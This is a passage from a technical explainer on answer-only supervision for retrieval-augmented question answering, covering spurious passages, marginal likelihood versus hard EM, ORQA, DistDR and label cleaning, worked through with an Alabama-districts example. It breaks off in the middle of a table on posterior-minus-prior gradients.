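# Training retrieval-augmented question answering on answers alone, and the shortcuts models can learn

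## What is answer-only supervision in retrieval-augmented question answering?

A retrieval-augmented question answering system takes a question in ordinary language, searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, and produces an answer from them. Answer-only supervision is one way to train such a system. The training data pair each question with its correct answer but do not label the passages that support it, so the only feedback during training is whether the final answer was right. Researchers also call this weak or distant supervision.

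In open-domain question answering, the system receives only a question and has to search for the answer. *Retrieving and Reading*, a survey of the field by Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021), distinguishes this from reading comprehension, a narrower task in which the system also receives the text that holds the answer. Answer-only supervision is mainly an issue in the open-domain case, because the training data don't specify which of several million passages the answer should come from.

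### From a corpus to an answer

A retrieval-augmented system might be asked how many districts the state of Alabama has, with "seven" as the expected answer. It starts from a corpus, a fixed collection of documents, which its builders cut into short passages. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, cut English Wikipedia into just over 13 million passages. A component called the retriever scores the passages against the question and keeps the few that score highest. Some retrievers score by shared words, including BM25, a standard search-engine formula that needs no training. Others convert the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), which training can adjust, and multiply the two vectors together to get a score. The reader, usually a neural language model, then receives the question and these passages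 and produces the answer. Many readers copy a stretch of words, called a span, from a passage, while others write the answer freely.

For the copying kind, Lee and colleagues write the score of a candidate answer as a sum:

$$S(b,s,q) = S_{retr}(b,q) + S_{read}(b,s,q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *b* a passage and *s* a span inside that passage. The system outputs the text of the pair (*b*, *s*) that scores highest. Different pairs can yield the same text, as when the word "seven" appears in two passages. This ambiguity causes most of the problems with answer-only training. Search agents, which are language models that write their own queries over several steps, make more unlabelled choices before answering, but the same ambiguity remains.

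### Three levels of label

Training examples vary in how much they show about how to reach the answer. At minimum, an example includes the answer string, such as "seven". A richer example also identifies gold evidence, a passage marked as supporting the answer, either by an annotator or through the way the dataset was built. The richest examples record the full chain of reasoning, which matters for multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining facts from two or more passages. For the question of what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died, a full chain links Giles to Belfast, Belfast to Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland to the pound sterling, with a supporting paragraph for each step.

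Five datasets come up again and again in this research, and they differ in which of these labels they supply.

- *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), consists of real Google queries. Where the page allows it, an annotator marks a short answer and the paragraph or table that contains the information behind it, so the dataset has gold evidence.
- *TriviaQA*, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), consists of questions and answers from trivia websites, plus documents that a program collected afterwards. Apart from a small hand-checked subset, it has no gold evidence.
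- *SQuAD*, by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), consists of questions that crowd workers wrote about a Wikipedia paragraph in front of them. That paragraph is the gold evidence.
- *HotpotQA*, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), consists mostly of multi-hop questions over two Wikipedia paragraphs. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, which gives gold evidence down to the sentence.
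- *MuSiQue*, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), consists of questions with two to four hops, and supplies gold evidence along with every sub-question and intermediate answer.

Answer strings are easy to collect because people already write questions with answers for other purposes. Joshi and colleagues took almost 96,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league sites. Labeling evidence requires someone to read the source text. The annotators of Natural Questions spent an average of 80 seconds on each example, including the time to judge the question and mark the short answer. That comes to roughly 6,800 hours for the 307,373 training examples, and they found a supporting passage on the page for only 49% of the examples. The crowd work for MuSiQue's roughly 25,000 questions cost only about 11,000 dollars, but Trivedi and colleagues composed those questions from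 single-hop ones in five earlier datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, whose makers had already linked each question to a supporting text.

SQuAD avoids much of the expense by giving writers a paragraph of evidence and asking them for questions about it. Because the writers could see the paragraph, their questions share an unnatural number of words with it. The 100,000-odd questions also come from only 536 articles. Lee and colleagues advise against using SQuAD to train or test open-domain systems that learn to retrieve.

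Evidence labels have problems besides their cost. Zhao, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation*, point out that such labels are tied to one corpus, so a label that names a Wikipedia paragraph doesn't help a system that searches medical records. They also note that annotators usually mark one set of passages when several would do. For example, a HotpotQA question asks in which state the materials scientist Sang-Wook Cheong works. The marked evidence is Cheong's own article and the article on Rutgers University, but the article on the history of Rutgers also places the university in New Jersey. A system that correctly picks the history article would still be marked wrong. Yang and colleagues also found that crowd workers agreed less on the supporting sentences than on the answers.

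In the original HotpotQA experiments, the model received ten paragraphs, including the two it needed. Training it on the sentences marked as evidence, as well as on the answers, raised its answer score only from 56.2 to 58.3 (on the F1 scale explained below). Giving it only the marked sentences to read raised the score to 67.0. The right evidence therefore helped the model considerably, and Yang and colleagues suspected that their method of training on the labels was poor.

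Answer-only training can still use a dataset that includes gold evidence. Lee and colleagues discarded the evidence documents in Natural Questions and kept the questions and short answers. Zhao and colleagues trained without the evidence labels in HotpotQA, then used them to measure how often their system had found the labeled passages.

### What the answer label leaves open

The Alabama question comes from Lee and colleagues, who set two passages side by side. Here is a slightly extended version.

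- Passage A describes Alabama's seven congressional districts.
- Passage B says that Alabama is one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods.
- Passage C is about Alabama's rivers and does not contain the word "seven".

Passage A is evidence. Passage B is a spurious passage because it contains the answer string but does not support the answer to this question. The label "seven" rules out C, which has no matching span, but does not distinguish A from B. A reader that copies "seven" from the sentence about food tax gets the same credit as one that copies it from the sentence about districts. String matching can also miss passages that support the answer. A passage that listed the districts one by one, or wrote "7", would support the answer but be ruled out along with C.

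Estimates of how common passages like B are depend on whether one counts whole documents or retrieved passages. Joshi and colleagues had a person check whether TriviaQA's documents, all of which contain the answer string, also contain the facts needed to answer. They did for 79.7% of questions with Wikipedia documents and 75.4% with web documents. One counterexample is a question about which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War. A sentence that introduces *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 adventure film directed by J. Lee Thompson contains the answer but doesn't mention the campaign. The documents average nearly 2,900 words, so the missing fact is more likely to appear elsewhere in them than in a single passage. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) reports a check closer to what a retriever deals with, though on a very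 small sample of 20 training questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of the top three passages contained the answer. For 30% of these questions, the passages with the answer gave no evidence for it.

In a larger count, *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) searched 97 million web documents for answers to Natural Questions. For 73.9% of the questions, at least one of the top 100 documents contained the answer string. After a language model discarded the coincidental matches, 66.2% still had a supporting document, so about one matched question in ten had only coincidental matches. Spurious matches must be more common among individual documents, because a question needed only one supporting document out of 100 to be counted as supported.

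### Scoring the answer

The usual scores for these systems look only at the answer string. Exact match is the percentage of predictions that are identical to one of the accepted answers, once the scoring program has removed punctuation and articles and, in most versions, capital letters. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the prediction and the accepted answer as bags of words and combines precision *P* (the share of predicted words that are in the accepted answer) with recall *R* (the share of the accepted answer's words that are in the prediction):

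$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the system outputs "seven congressional districts" and the accepted answer is "seven", exact match is 0. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5. When a question has several accepted answers, Rajpurkar and colleagues take the best F1 among them, then average over all questions. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on their test set, losing points mostly because they disagreed about inessential words.

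Exact match is still commonly used; *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) applies it to MuSiQue. Some researchers also use a language model as a judge. Gu and colleagues report both scores, which mostly differ by a few points, and neither is always higher. Like exact match, a judge that sees only the output and the accepted answers cannot detect that "seven" came from the food-tax passage.

HotpotQA has a joint score that covers both the answer and the evidence. For each question, it multiplies answer precision by supporting-sentence precision, does the same with recall, and computes a joint F1 from the products. In the ten-paragraph setting, Yang and colleagues' baseline model gave the exact answer to 44.4% of the development questions, but it also identified exactly the right set of supporting sentences for only 11.6%. This standard is strict, and human workers reached only 52.3% on it,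 but an answer score alone would not show the gap between 44.4% and 11.6%.

### Answers from memory

A reader may also not need a passage, because language models absorb facts from the text they train on. The facts stored in a model's weights are called its parametric memory. The standard way to test this memory is to give the model only the question, which *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls closed-book question answering.

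Gu and colleagues could trace where such knowledge comes from because they used nanochat, a family of small language models whose training text is public. A model with 1.9 billion parameters scored 19.6% closed-book on questions from Natural Questions that had a supporting document in that text, and 0.8% on those for which they found none. Giving it a passage containing the answer raised the 19.6% to 46.8%. Passages helped, but the model could answer a fair number of questions without them, and training on answers alone rewards a correct answer equally whether it came from the passage or from what the model learned in earlier training.

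### Shortcuts, and why the right answer is not enough

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes move. Rules based on shape, position or number of white pixels all fit the original data, so a test set with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned.

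In question answering, a shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on the training data without using the evidence in the intended way. The system could answer "seven" for Alabama by reading the number of districts in passage A, by taking whatever number appears near the word "Alabama", or by recalling the figure from its weights.

That list includes two different failures. In one, the system chooses the wrong passage, either because the retriever ranks B above A or because the reader receives both and copies from B. In the other, the retriever ranks passage A first, but the reader does not use it and would have output "seven" whatever A contained. Comparing the chosen passage with the gold evidence detects the first failure but not the second, where the chosen passage is the correct one.

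Neither failure would matter much in a quiz over documents that never change. But suppose Alabama lost a seat after a census and Wikipedia's editors changed passage A to "six". A system that reads A would now answer six, while one that relies on B or on memory would still answer seven. If instead one of the seven states in passage B cut its tax on food, Alabama would still have seven districts, but the system that relies on B would now get the number wrong. Learning such shortcuts can also cause errors on other questions. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (2021) warns that training on spurious routes to an answer can lead a model to wrong answers later. For example, a retriever rewarded for fetching the food-tax sentence may fetch similarly irrelevant passages when asked how many districts Georgia has.

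These shortcuts also affect users who check sources. If the system cites passage B, the user finds a remark about food tax, which gives no reason to believe the answer, even though it is true. If the reader model answers from memory and cites passage A, the passage does support the answer, so the user wrongly concludes that the model relied on it. That user will be misled if the passage later changes and the model keeps giving the same answer.

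## How does finding the answer string in a passage train evidence selection?

The easiest way to turn question-answer pairs into evidence labels is to search passages for the answer string. A program sends each training question to an existing search engine, then labels the returned passages that contain the string as positive examples and the rest as negative. The retriever trains on these labels as if a person had made them. For the Alabama question, the program would label passages A (the congressional districts) and B (the food tax) as positive and passage C (the rivers) as negative.

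Builders usually treat a passage containing the answer string as evidence only if it ranks highly for the question, because the match is then less likely to be accidental. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2020) write in *Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT* that DPR, an influential retriever published the same year, trained on gold evidence where a dataset supplied it and on positives found with BM25 where it didn't. The rule also needs an answer that works as a search term. Zhao and colleagues left out HotpotQA's comparison questions because a "yes" or "no" can't be matched to a passage.

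A question often has several positives. The training program can choose among them by a fixed rule, such as always using the first mention of the answer, or it can treat the choice of evidence as a latent variable, which isn't recorded in the training data and which the model has to infer.

### Marginal likelihood and hard EM

Two training objectives take this second route. Both start from the retriever's scores. If $s_i$ is the score of passage *i*, the retriever converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

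$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Let *Z* be the set of retrieved passages that contain the answer string. The marginal-likelihood objective adds up the probabilities of all the passages in *Z* and penalizes the model when the total is low:

$$L_{\text{marginal}} = -\log \sum_{i \in Z} p_i$$

In the full marginal likelihood, each term also includes the probability that the reader produces the right answer from that passage. Here, string matching replaces that probability with 1 if the passage contains the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

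Hard EM replaces the sum with a maximum:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log \max_{i \in Z} p_i$$

Expectation-maximization (EM) is a general method for learning with hidden quantities. It alternates between estimating those quantities with the current model and updating the model to fit the estimates. The "hard" version selects the most likely candidate and trains the model on it as if it were the gold evidence.

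Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, criticize the sum for two reasons. A model can achieve a perfect score by putting all its probability on any subset of *Z*, even one that contains only spurious candidates. The sum also doesn't match how the system is used at test time, when the system outputs only its single best candidate.

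### The Alabama example in numbers

Suppose the retriever gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.5 and C 0.3. A and B are in *Z*. The marginal-likelihood loss is −log(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.36. The loss would be the same if A had all 0.7 and B had nothing, or the other way round.

Training changes each passage's score in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the objective improves as that score rises. Under marginal likelihood, the gradient for a passage in *Z* is its share of the probability within *Z* minus its current probability. This is 0.2/0.7 − 0.2 for A and 0.5/0.7 − 0.5 for B. Under hard EM, the gradient for the chosen passage is one minus its probability. Under both objectives, the gradient for every other passage is the negative of its probability.

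| Passage | Current probability | Push from marginal likelihood | Push from hard EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, districts (evidence) | 0.2 | +0.086 | −0.2 |
| B, food tax (spurious) | 0.5 | +0.214 | +0.5 |
| C, rivers | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The spurious passage, B, gains the most under both objectives. If training added these numbers directly to the scores, marginal likelihood would raise B from 0.5 to about 0.58 and A, the real evidence, only from 0.2 to 0.21. Hard EM would raise B to 0.68 and lower A to 0.14.

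If the starting probabilities are swapped, so that A has 0.5 and B has 0.2, the pushes swap too, and A gets +0.214 from marginal likelihood or +0.5 from hard EM. The label is the same in both cases, so the retriever's starting probabilities determine which passage benefits more.

The same arithmetic applies when string matching misses a passage that supports the answer. If C listed the seven districts by name without using the word "seven", it would still get −0.3.

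Unlike in the example, a real retriever can't adjust the score of one passage in isolation. The same network scores passages for every question, so what it learns from other questions also changes the scores of A and B. The food-tax sentence is an accident of this one question, whereas passages that name the thing asked about and state the relevant fact turn up for thousands of questions. The general pattern may therefore be easier to learn than each separate accident. Whether it is depends on conditions that researchers have tried to state formally, but this possibility at least explains how training can recover from a bad start on a particular question.

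### Building a first retriever: ORQA

ORQA, introduced by Lee and colleagues in 2019, was the first system to learn its retriever and reader together from questions and answers alone, with no conventional search engine to propose passages. Without one, a retriever starting from random weights would almost never return a passage containing the answer, so the system would have almost nothing to learn from.

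To solve this, they pre-trained the retriever on the inverse cloze task, which needs no questions. In an ordinary cloze test, the reader uses the context to fill in a missing piece of text. Here the model gets the piece and has to find the context.

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and pick one of its sentences at random. This sentence plays the part of a question.
2. In 90% of cases, delete the sentence from the passage. The remaining text plays the part of the evidence.
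3. Mix that text with the passages belonging to the other examples in the batch, which held 4,096 examples.
4. Train the retriever to give the true context the highest score, and repeat for 100,000 steps.

One of their examples is a passage about zebras. The chosen sentence says that they are generally slower than horses but can outrun predators thanks to their stamina. It doesn't contain the word "zebra", so the retriever has to use its meaning to match it with text about how zebras walk, trot and zigzag. This resembles answering a question, where the evidence must be about the right thing and contain information that the question lacks.

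After pre-training, Lee and colleagues computed a vector for each of the 13 million passages once and froze them. Only the question side of the retriever, along with the reader, continued to learn from question-answer pairs. They used two marginal-likelihood losses and added them together:

$$L_{\text{early}} = -\log \sum_{\substack{b \in \text{TOP}(5000)\\ a \in b}} P(b \mid q) \qquad L_{\text{full}} = -\log \sum_{b \in \text{TOP}(5)} \; \sum_{\substack{s \in b\\ s = a}} P(b, s \mid q)$$

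The early loss covers the 5,000 passages that the retriever ranks highest and rewards the retriever for favoring those that contain the answer *a*. It doesn't involve the reader, so it takes little computation even over that many passages. The full loss covers only the top five passages, but it includes the reader and sums over every matching span *s* in them. Training discarded an example when neither set contained a match. A random retriever would have caused nearly every example to be discarded, but after pretraining on the inverse cloze task, fewer than 10% were.

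Using 5,000 passages has a drawback for an answer such as "seven", since that many passages about districts, states and Alabama are bound to include many like B. Lee and colleagues relied on pre-training to make the retriever favor supporting passages before training with these losses began.

The ORQA paper compared its system with one that used the same kind of reader but took its passages from BM25. The five test datasets include two not mentioned earlier: WebQuestions, whose questions were sampled from Google's search suggestions, and CuratedTrec, which draws on search logs. The table gives exact-match scores on the test sets.

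| Dataset | BM25 | ORQA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTrec | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers. In the three datasets where ORQA won, people asked because they wanted to know. The writers of TriviaQA and SQuAD questions already knew the answers, and their questions contain many hints that also appear in the evidence. Matching exact words works very well on such questions, but ORQA's vectors of 128 numbers can't record every word in a passage. For example, when asked for the release date of *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down*, ORQA retrieved a passage about the original book and gave that book's date, while BM25 found the right passage.

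Two further results bear on how much the retriever's starting point matters. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with passage vectors from two older language models instead of the inverse cloze task, and fine-tuned the question side in the same way. Exact match on Natural Questions was 4.0 and 4.7, compared with 33.3 for ORQA. Part of that gap must come from the frozen passage vectors, which training could not improve, so the gap isn't a pure measure of how far training on the answer label can misdirect a weak retriever. Still, the results show that the label was far from enough to make up for a weak start.

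They also varied how often step 2 deletes the sentence. When they always deleted it, the retriever never learned that shared words are a useful clue, and exact match on the Natural Questions development set fell by almost 10 points. When they never deleted it, the retriever only had to find the identical sentence, and exact match fell by 6 points, to roughly the level of BM25.

These scores measure only whether the answers are correct. Some individual cases of retrieval are encouraging. When asked how many senators each US state has, ORQA found a sentence saying that two senators represent each state, while BM25 returned the Georgia constitution's limit of 56 members in the state senate. But exact match doesn't show how many of ORQA's other correct answers came from passages like B.

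### Hard EM in practice

Min and colleagues worked on a somewhat easier problem. Either a conventional search engine had already retrieved the text or the dataset supplied it, and the model had to learn which candidate in the text was right. In their example, the question is which composer the pianist Clara Wieck married in 1840. The document mentions Robert Schumann six times, once in connection with an episode of *Seinfeld*, and only the fourth mention answers the question.

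The approach requires listing the candidates in advance, and the list must be fairly short. The open-domain version of Natural Questions had an average of 1.8 candidates per question and a median of 1, so for many questions the model had nothing to choose between. Open-domain TriviaQA had an average of 6.7 and a median of 4. Min and colleagues also tested tasks in which the candidates are calculations or database queries. In DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic on a paragraph, an average of 8.2 different calculations per question gave the right number. In WikiSQL, where the model writes a query to a table, the average was 346 but the median was only 5.

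Hard EM did better than marginal likelihood on all six datasets, and better than always taking the first candidate on the five where Min and colleagues tried that. They report gains of 2 to 10 points over earlier methods. On open-domain Natural Questions, exact match was 23.6 with the first mention, 25.8 with marginal likelihood and 28.1 with hard EM. On open-domain TriviaQA, the same three methods scored 48.1, 47.4 and 50.9, so marginal likelihood did slightly worse than taking the first mention. Min and colleagues suspect that the first mention does well because answers tend to come early in a paragraph.

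This may seem surprising, since hard EM pushed the true evidence down in the Alabama example, but one of Min and colleagues' training records helps explain it. A DROP question asks how many sports are featured in the Asian Games but are not Olympic sports, and the answer is 10. The correct calculation is 34 − 24, but "eight + two", which uses two unrelated numbers from the paragraph, also gives 10. The hard EM model ranked "eight + two" first after 1,000 training steps but had switched to 34 − 24 by 2,000. The model trained with marginal likelihood still preferred "eight + two" after 8,000 steps. Both calculations match the question's label, so the label can't have caused the switch, and the model must have improved because of what it learned on other questions. However, this is only one question, which Min and colleagues picked as an illustration.

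They also checked whether correct answers came from correct candidates. In samples of 50 development examples each from DROP and NarrativeQA (questions about stories), the model had used the right candidate for 92% and 98% of its correct answers, respectively. On WikiSQL, which comes with reference queries, 88.5% of the 7,110 queries that gave the right answer were identical to the reference, and some of the others were also valid. These rates are high, but the tasks supplied the text or table, so they don't show how often a retriever choosing from millions of passages would be right.

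Hard EM was also less sensitive to bad candidates. When Min and colleagues loosened the matching rule on NarrativeQA, the average number of candidates rose from 4.3 to 7.1. The score fell from 56.1 to 51.1 with marginal likelihood, but only from 58.8 to 58.0 with hard EM.

Hard EM can reinforce an early mistake, so Min and colleagues mixed in marginal-likelihood updates, which raised their TriviaQA score by about two points. Shao, Shang and colleagues later tested longer lists of candidates in *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*. On WebQuestions, with an average of 52 candidates per question, hard EM scored 18.0 on exact match and marginal likelihood 18.4. When they trained on the 10,000 WikiSQL questions with the most candidates, more than 1,500 each on average, fewer than 14% of the hard EM model's queries matched the reference. With that many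 candidates, the one the model initially ranks highest is very unlikely to be right.

Shao and colleagues addressed this by adding a second model that tries to reconstruct the question from a candidate. The main model then trains on the candidate from which the question is easiest to reconstruct. A sentence about food tax, for example, gives little hint that the question was about districts. The method raised the share of matching queries on the difficult WikiSQL set to about 46%, and exact match on WebQuestions to 20.4. They also examined 50 DROP questions that their model, hard EM and a variant of hard EM had all answered correctly but by different calculations. Hard EM's calculation was right in 10% of these cases, compared with 58% for theirs. The sample includes only questions on which the calculations differed, so 10% is not hard EM's general success rate, but it shows that models can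 give the same correct answers while differing widely in how often their calculations are right.

### How often the label is wrong

The 30% figure for questions whose matching passages give no evidence, from *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi, is based on six cases out of 20. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so we can conclude little more than that the problem isn't negligible.

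A spurious passage can come close to supporting the answer. In one case, the question is who is in charge of enforcing the Pendleton Act of 1883, and the answer is the United States Civil Service Commission. The matching passage states only that the man who wrote the act later became the commission's first chairman. Someone who already knew the answer might well accept this as support.

In a larger comparison, *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions. The researchers wanted to train a small model to pick the single best passage for a phone to read. They asked the language model GPT-5.1 whether each retrieved passage contained enough evidence to answer the question, and its judgments agreed with string matching on 78% of passages. Some disagreements were string matching's false positives, in which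 the answer appeared in a list, a biographical note or an unrelated discussion. Others were false negatives, in which the passage supported the answer through a paraphrase, another name for the same thing or an indirect description.

Chang and colleagues call this comparison preliminary and don't report how much of the remaining 22% comes from each of the two kinds of error. GPT-5.1 may also be wrong in some of these cases. Its prompt contains the question and the passage but not the reference answer, so a passage that clearly supports a different answer could get a "yes". The 78% is best read as the agreement between two imperfect labels. It also can't be compared directly with the 30%, which is a share of questions and covers only passages with a match.

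### Better labels from a trained reader

Asai and colleagues then built cleaner labels, called evidentiality labels. They gave ten retrieved passages to a trained reader that takes in many passages at once, and ran it ten times, leaving out a different passage each time. They labeled a passage positive if the reader failed only without it, and negative if the reader succeeded only without it, because the passage had evidently been misleading the reader.

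This test leaves many passages without a label, because removing a passage makes no difference when another passage also supports the answer or when the reader has memorized it. Asai and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier on the clear cases and on gold evidence from Natural Questions. The classifier takes the question, the correct answer and one passage, and predicts whether the passage supports the answer. They then ran it over all the training passages. Because this method uses gold evidence, it isn't strictly answer-only supervision.

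The labels were usually correct. The researchers inspected passages containing the answer string for 50 questions and found that 95% of those labeled positive supported the answer, compared with only 4% of those labeled negative. They then trained a new reader to simultaneously produce the answer and predict each passage's label, this time without seeing the answer.

The effect on answers was modest. Exact match rose from 48.3 to 49.8 on Natural Questions and from 67.2 to 67.8 on TriviaQA. On the Natural Questions development set, a reader with no passage labels scored 46.9, one with string-match labels 47.3, and one with the full evidentiality labels 47.9. String-match labels helped a little and cleaning them more than doubled the gain, though these three scores span only one point.

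### Cleaning the labels in rounds

If a better starting retriever leads to better positives, an obvious next step is to train a retriever on the matches that BM25 finds, use it to find better matches, and train again on those.

Khattab and colleagues call their version of this method relevance-guided supervision. Their retriever, ColBERT, keeps a separate vector for every word, so it can compare a question and a passage in more detail than a system with one vector for each. In every round, the current retriever ranks passages for each training question. The program takes as positives the five highest-ranked passages that contain the answer, normally from the top 50, and draws negatives from passages in the top 1,000 that don't contain it. It then trains a new retriever on these positives and negatives. Because a retriever could keep selecting passages it already ranks highly, Khattab and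 colleagues reduce this risk by splitting the training questions in half, so that no retriever picks positives for questions it trained on.

Training ran for three rounds, and the first used positive passages from BM25. The retrieval scores are the percentage of test questions with the answer string in the top 20 passages. The exact match scores are for a reader trained on each retriever's output and evaluated on the development sets.

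| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in top 20, round 1 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 82.1 |
| Answer in top 20, round 2 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Answer in top 20, round 3 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| Exact match, round 1 | 47.1 | 69.5 | 49.4 |
| Exact match, round 2 | 48.6 | 70.2 | 51.0 |
| Exact match, round 3 | 47.9 | 69.8 | 51.8 |

Most of the improvement comes in the second round, and the gain is larger at the top of the ranking. On Natural Questions, the share of questions with the answer in the top-ranked passage rose by 5.7 points between rounds one and three, to 52.9%. The method also raised the top-20 score of a version of the retriever with one vector per passage from 74.0 to 77.2. DPR, which has a similar design, scored 78.4 after training on gold evidence.

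The retrieval scores are computed with the same rule as the training labels, so a retriever that learned to fetch the food-tax sentence would get full credit in both. Exact match is a partial check, because a reader has to pick the answer out of the other text. It improved less steadily than the retrieval scores, and on two of the datasets it fell in round three. Khattab and colleagues suggest that a stronger retriever also brings in more plausible wrong passages, which can confuse the reader.

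Zhao and colleagues' system, DistDR, provides better evidence because they could check it against gold labels it had never trained on. It applies hard EM to the whole corpus. In each round, the current retriever proposes passages for every training question, and the program discards those that don't contain the answer. The reader then tries to answer the question from each remaining passage, and the program discards the passages that lead to a wrong answer. The highest-ranked remaining passage becomes the positive example, and both the retriever and the reader train on it before the next round. For a multi-hop question, the system adds the first passage it finds to the question and searches again, so each candidate is a chain of two passages.

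The initial retriever also affected the results. The key passage for the second hop often shares no words with the question, so a word-matching search can miss it. For example, a question about Sang-Wook Cheong's state would not usually mention Rutgers. When Zhao and colleagues took their training chains from a word-matching search, the resulting retriever found both gold passages within its top ten chains for only 22.3% of HotpotQA questions. DistDR, which began from a neural retriever already trained on Natural Questions, reached 75.1%, close to the 73.6% and 75.3% scored by two systems trained on the gold evidence.

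DistDR's results were slightly less favorable on Natural Questions. It ranked a passage containing the answer first for 50.4% of questions, ahead of DPR trained on gold evidence (46.3%) and about level with ANCE, a stronger relative of DPR (50.9%). Its exact match was 40.5, compared with 41.5 for DPR and 46.0 for ANCE. Without gold evidence, DPR scored 37.9 and ANCE scored 38.3.

The reader's veto is meant to reject passages that contain the answer string but don't support the answer, such as one that only describes the New York Yankees as a professional baseball team when the question is who has played in the most World Series games. Without the veto, the HotpotQA figure fell from 75.1% to 72.1%.

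By the last round, 65% of the chains that DistDR chose for training matched the gold evidence. Zhao and colleagues read 50 of those that didn't. In 28%, the chain was a valid alternative that the annotators hadn't marked, and in 38%, a single passage was enough to answer a question that was supposed to need two. The remaining 34% were wrong, which would be about 12% of all the chosen chains if the sample is typical (34% of the 35% that didn't match). Training only on the chains that matched the gold evidence made the retriever much worse, at 53.1%, so the others did more good than harm, although removing them also left far fewer training examples.

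The errors that survived occurred where the text contained only one possible answer of the right type. One question was which New York county contains the sister school of Zimbabwe's Guwe Secondary School. DistDR picked an article on the University of Zimbabwe followed by one on East Rockaway High School, which is the wrong school but is also in Nassau County. Nassau was the only county in the text, so the reader gave it as the answer and the chain passed the test. The food-tax sentence could survive in the same way. Its only number is "seven", so a reader would probably choose that if the question called for a number.

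### Labels from language models

Recent work increasingly uses a large language model to read each passage and decide whether it supports the answer. Chang and colleagues trained their selector with the marginal likelihood loss described above, which sums over all the positives, but they used GPT-5.1's judgments to determine which passages count as positive. By those same judgments, the retriever's top passage supported the answer for 45.0% of TriviaQA questions, and the selector's choice did for 49.6%. On PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the figure rose from 61.7% to 70.9%. Such labels need no human annotators, but they add another model's judgment about what counts as evidence, which the answers alone can't provide.

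Language models can also label many passages per question, which again raises the problem of how to combine them. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (Wang, Tang and Zhang, 2026) compared several objectives on labels from language models and on mixtures of language-model and human labels. LSEPair was the most reliable. SumMargLH, which appears to be a form of marginal likelihood judging by its name, was highly sensitive to the quality of the positives. Min and colleagues had found a similar problem with noisy candidates in 2019.

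Other researchers focus on false negatives, which are passages wrongly treated as negative, like the one that lists Alabama's districts without the word "seven". *ARHN* (2026) describes them as a persistent source of noise in training and uses openly available language models to relabel difficult negatives. *RRRA* (2025) trains a small add-on to estimate how likely each negative is to be a mistake, and adjusts that negative's weight in training accordingly.

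Evaluation still uses string matching. *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025) trains DPR with up to three positive passages per question, but measures success as the percentage of top-ranked passages that contain the answer, so passage B counts as a success.

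## How can the reader's success train the retriever?

String matching gives a passage full credit for containing the word "seven", whatever else it contains. For a finer measure, the reader can read each passage separately during training, and the retriever can credit each one according to how probable it makes the correct answer. If "seven" is much more probable after the passage on districts than after the one on food tax, the first gets more credit, even though both contain the word. If the reader writes its answers instead of copying them from the passage, a passage can get credit without containing the answer string.

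### Posterior minus prior

The objective is the full marginal likelihood, which the string-matching version simplified. As before, $p_i$ is the retriever's probability for passage *i* and $s_i$ is the score behind it. Let $r_i$ be the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer after reading passage *i*. The system's overall probability of the correct answer is

$$M = \sum_i r_i\, p_i$$

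and training tries to raise log *M*. Raising the score $s_j$ a little increases $p_j$ at the rate $p_j(1-p_j)$ and reduces every other $p_i$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. The effect on *M* is therefore $p_j(r_j - M)$, and dividing by *M* gives the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\frac{\partial \log M}{\partial s_j} = \frac{r_j\, p_j}{M} - p_j$$

The last term is the passage's prior probability, which the retriever assigns without using the answer. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the passage's posterior probability given the correct answer, so the gradient is the posterior minus the prior. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) derived an equivalent formula in *REALM* and pointed out that a passage's score rises only if the reader gives the correct answer a higher probability with that passage than it does on average. That average is *M*, the mean of the reader's probabilities weighted by the retriever's.

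Suppose the reader gives "seven" a probability of 0.9 after reading passage A, 0.1 after B and 0.05 after C. Then *M* is 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.015 = 0.245.

| Passage | Prior | Reader's probability of "seven" | Posterior | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
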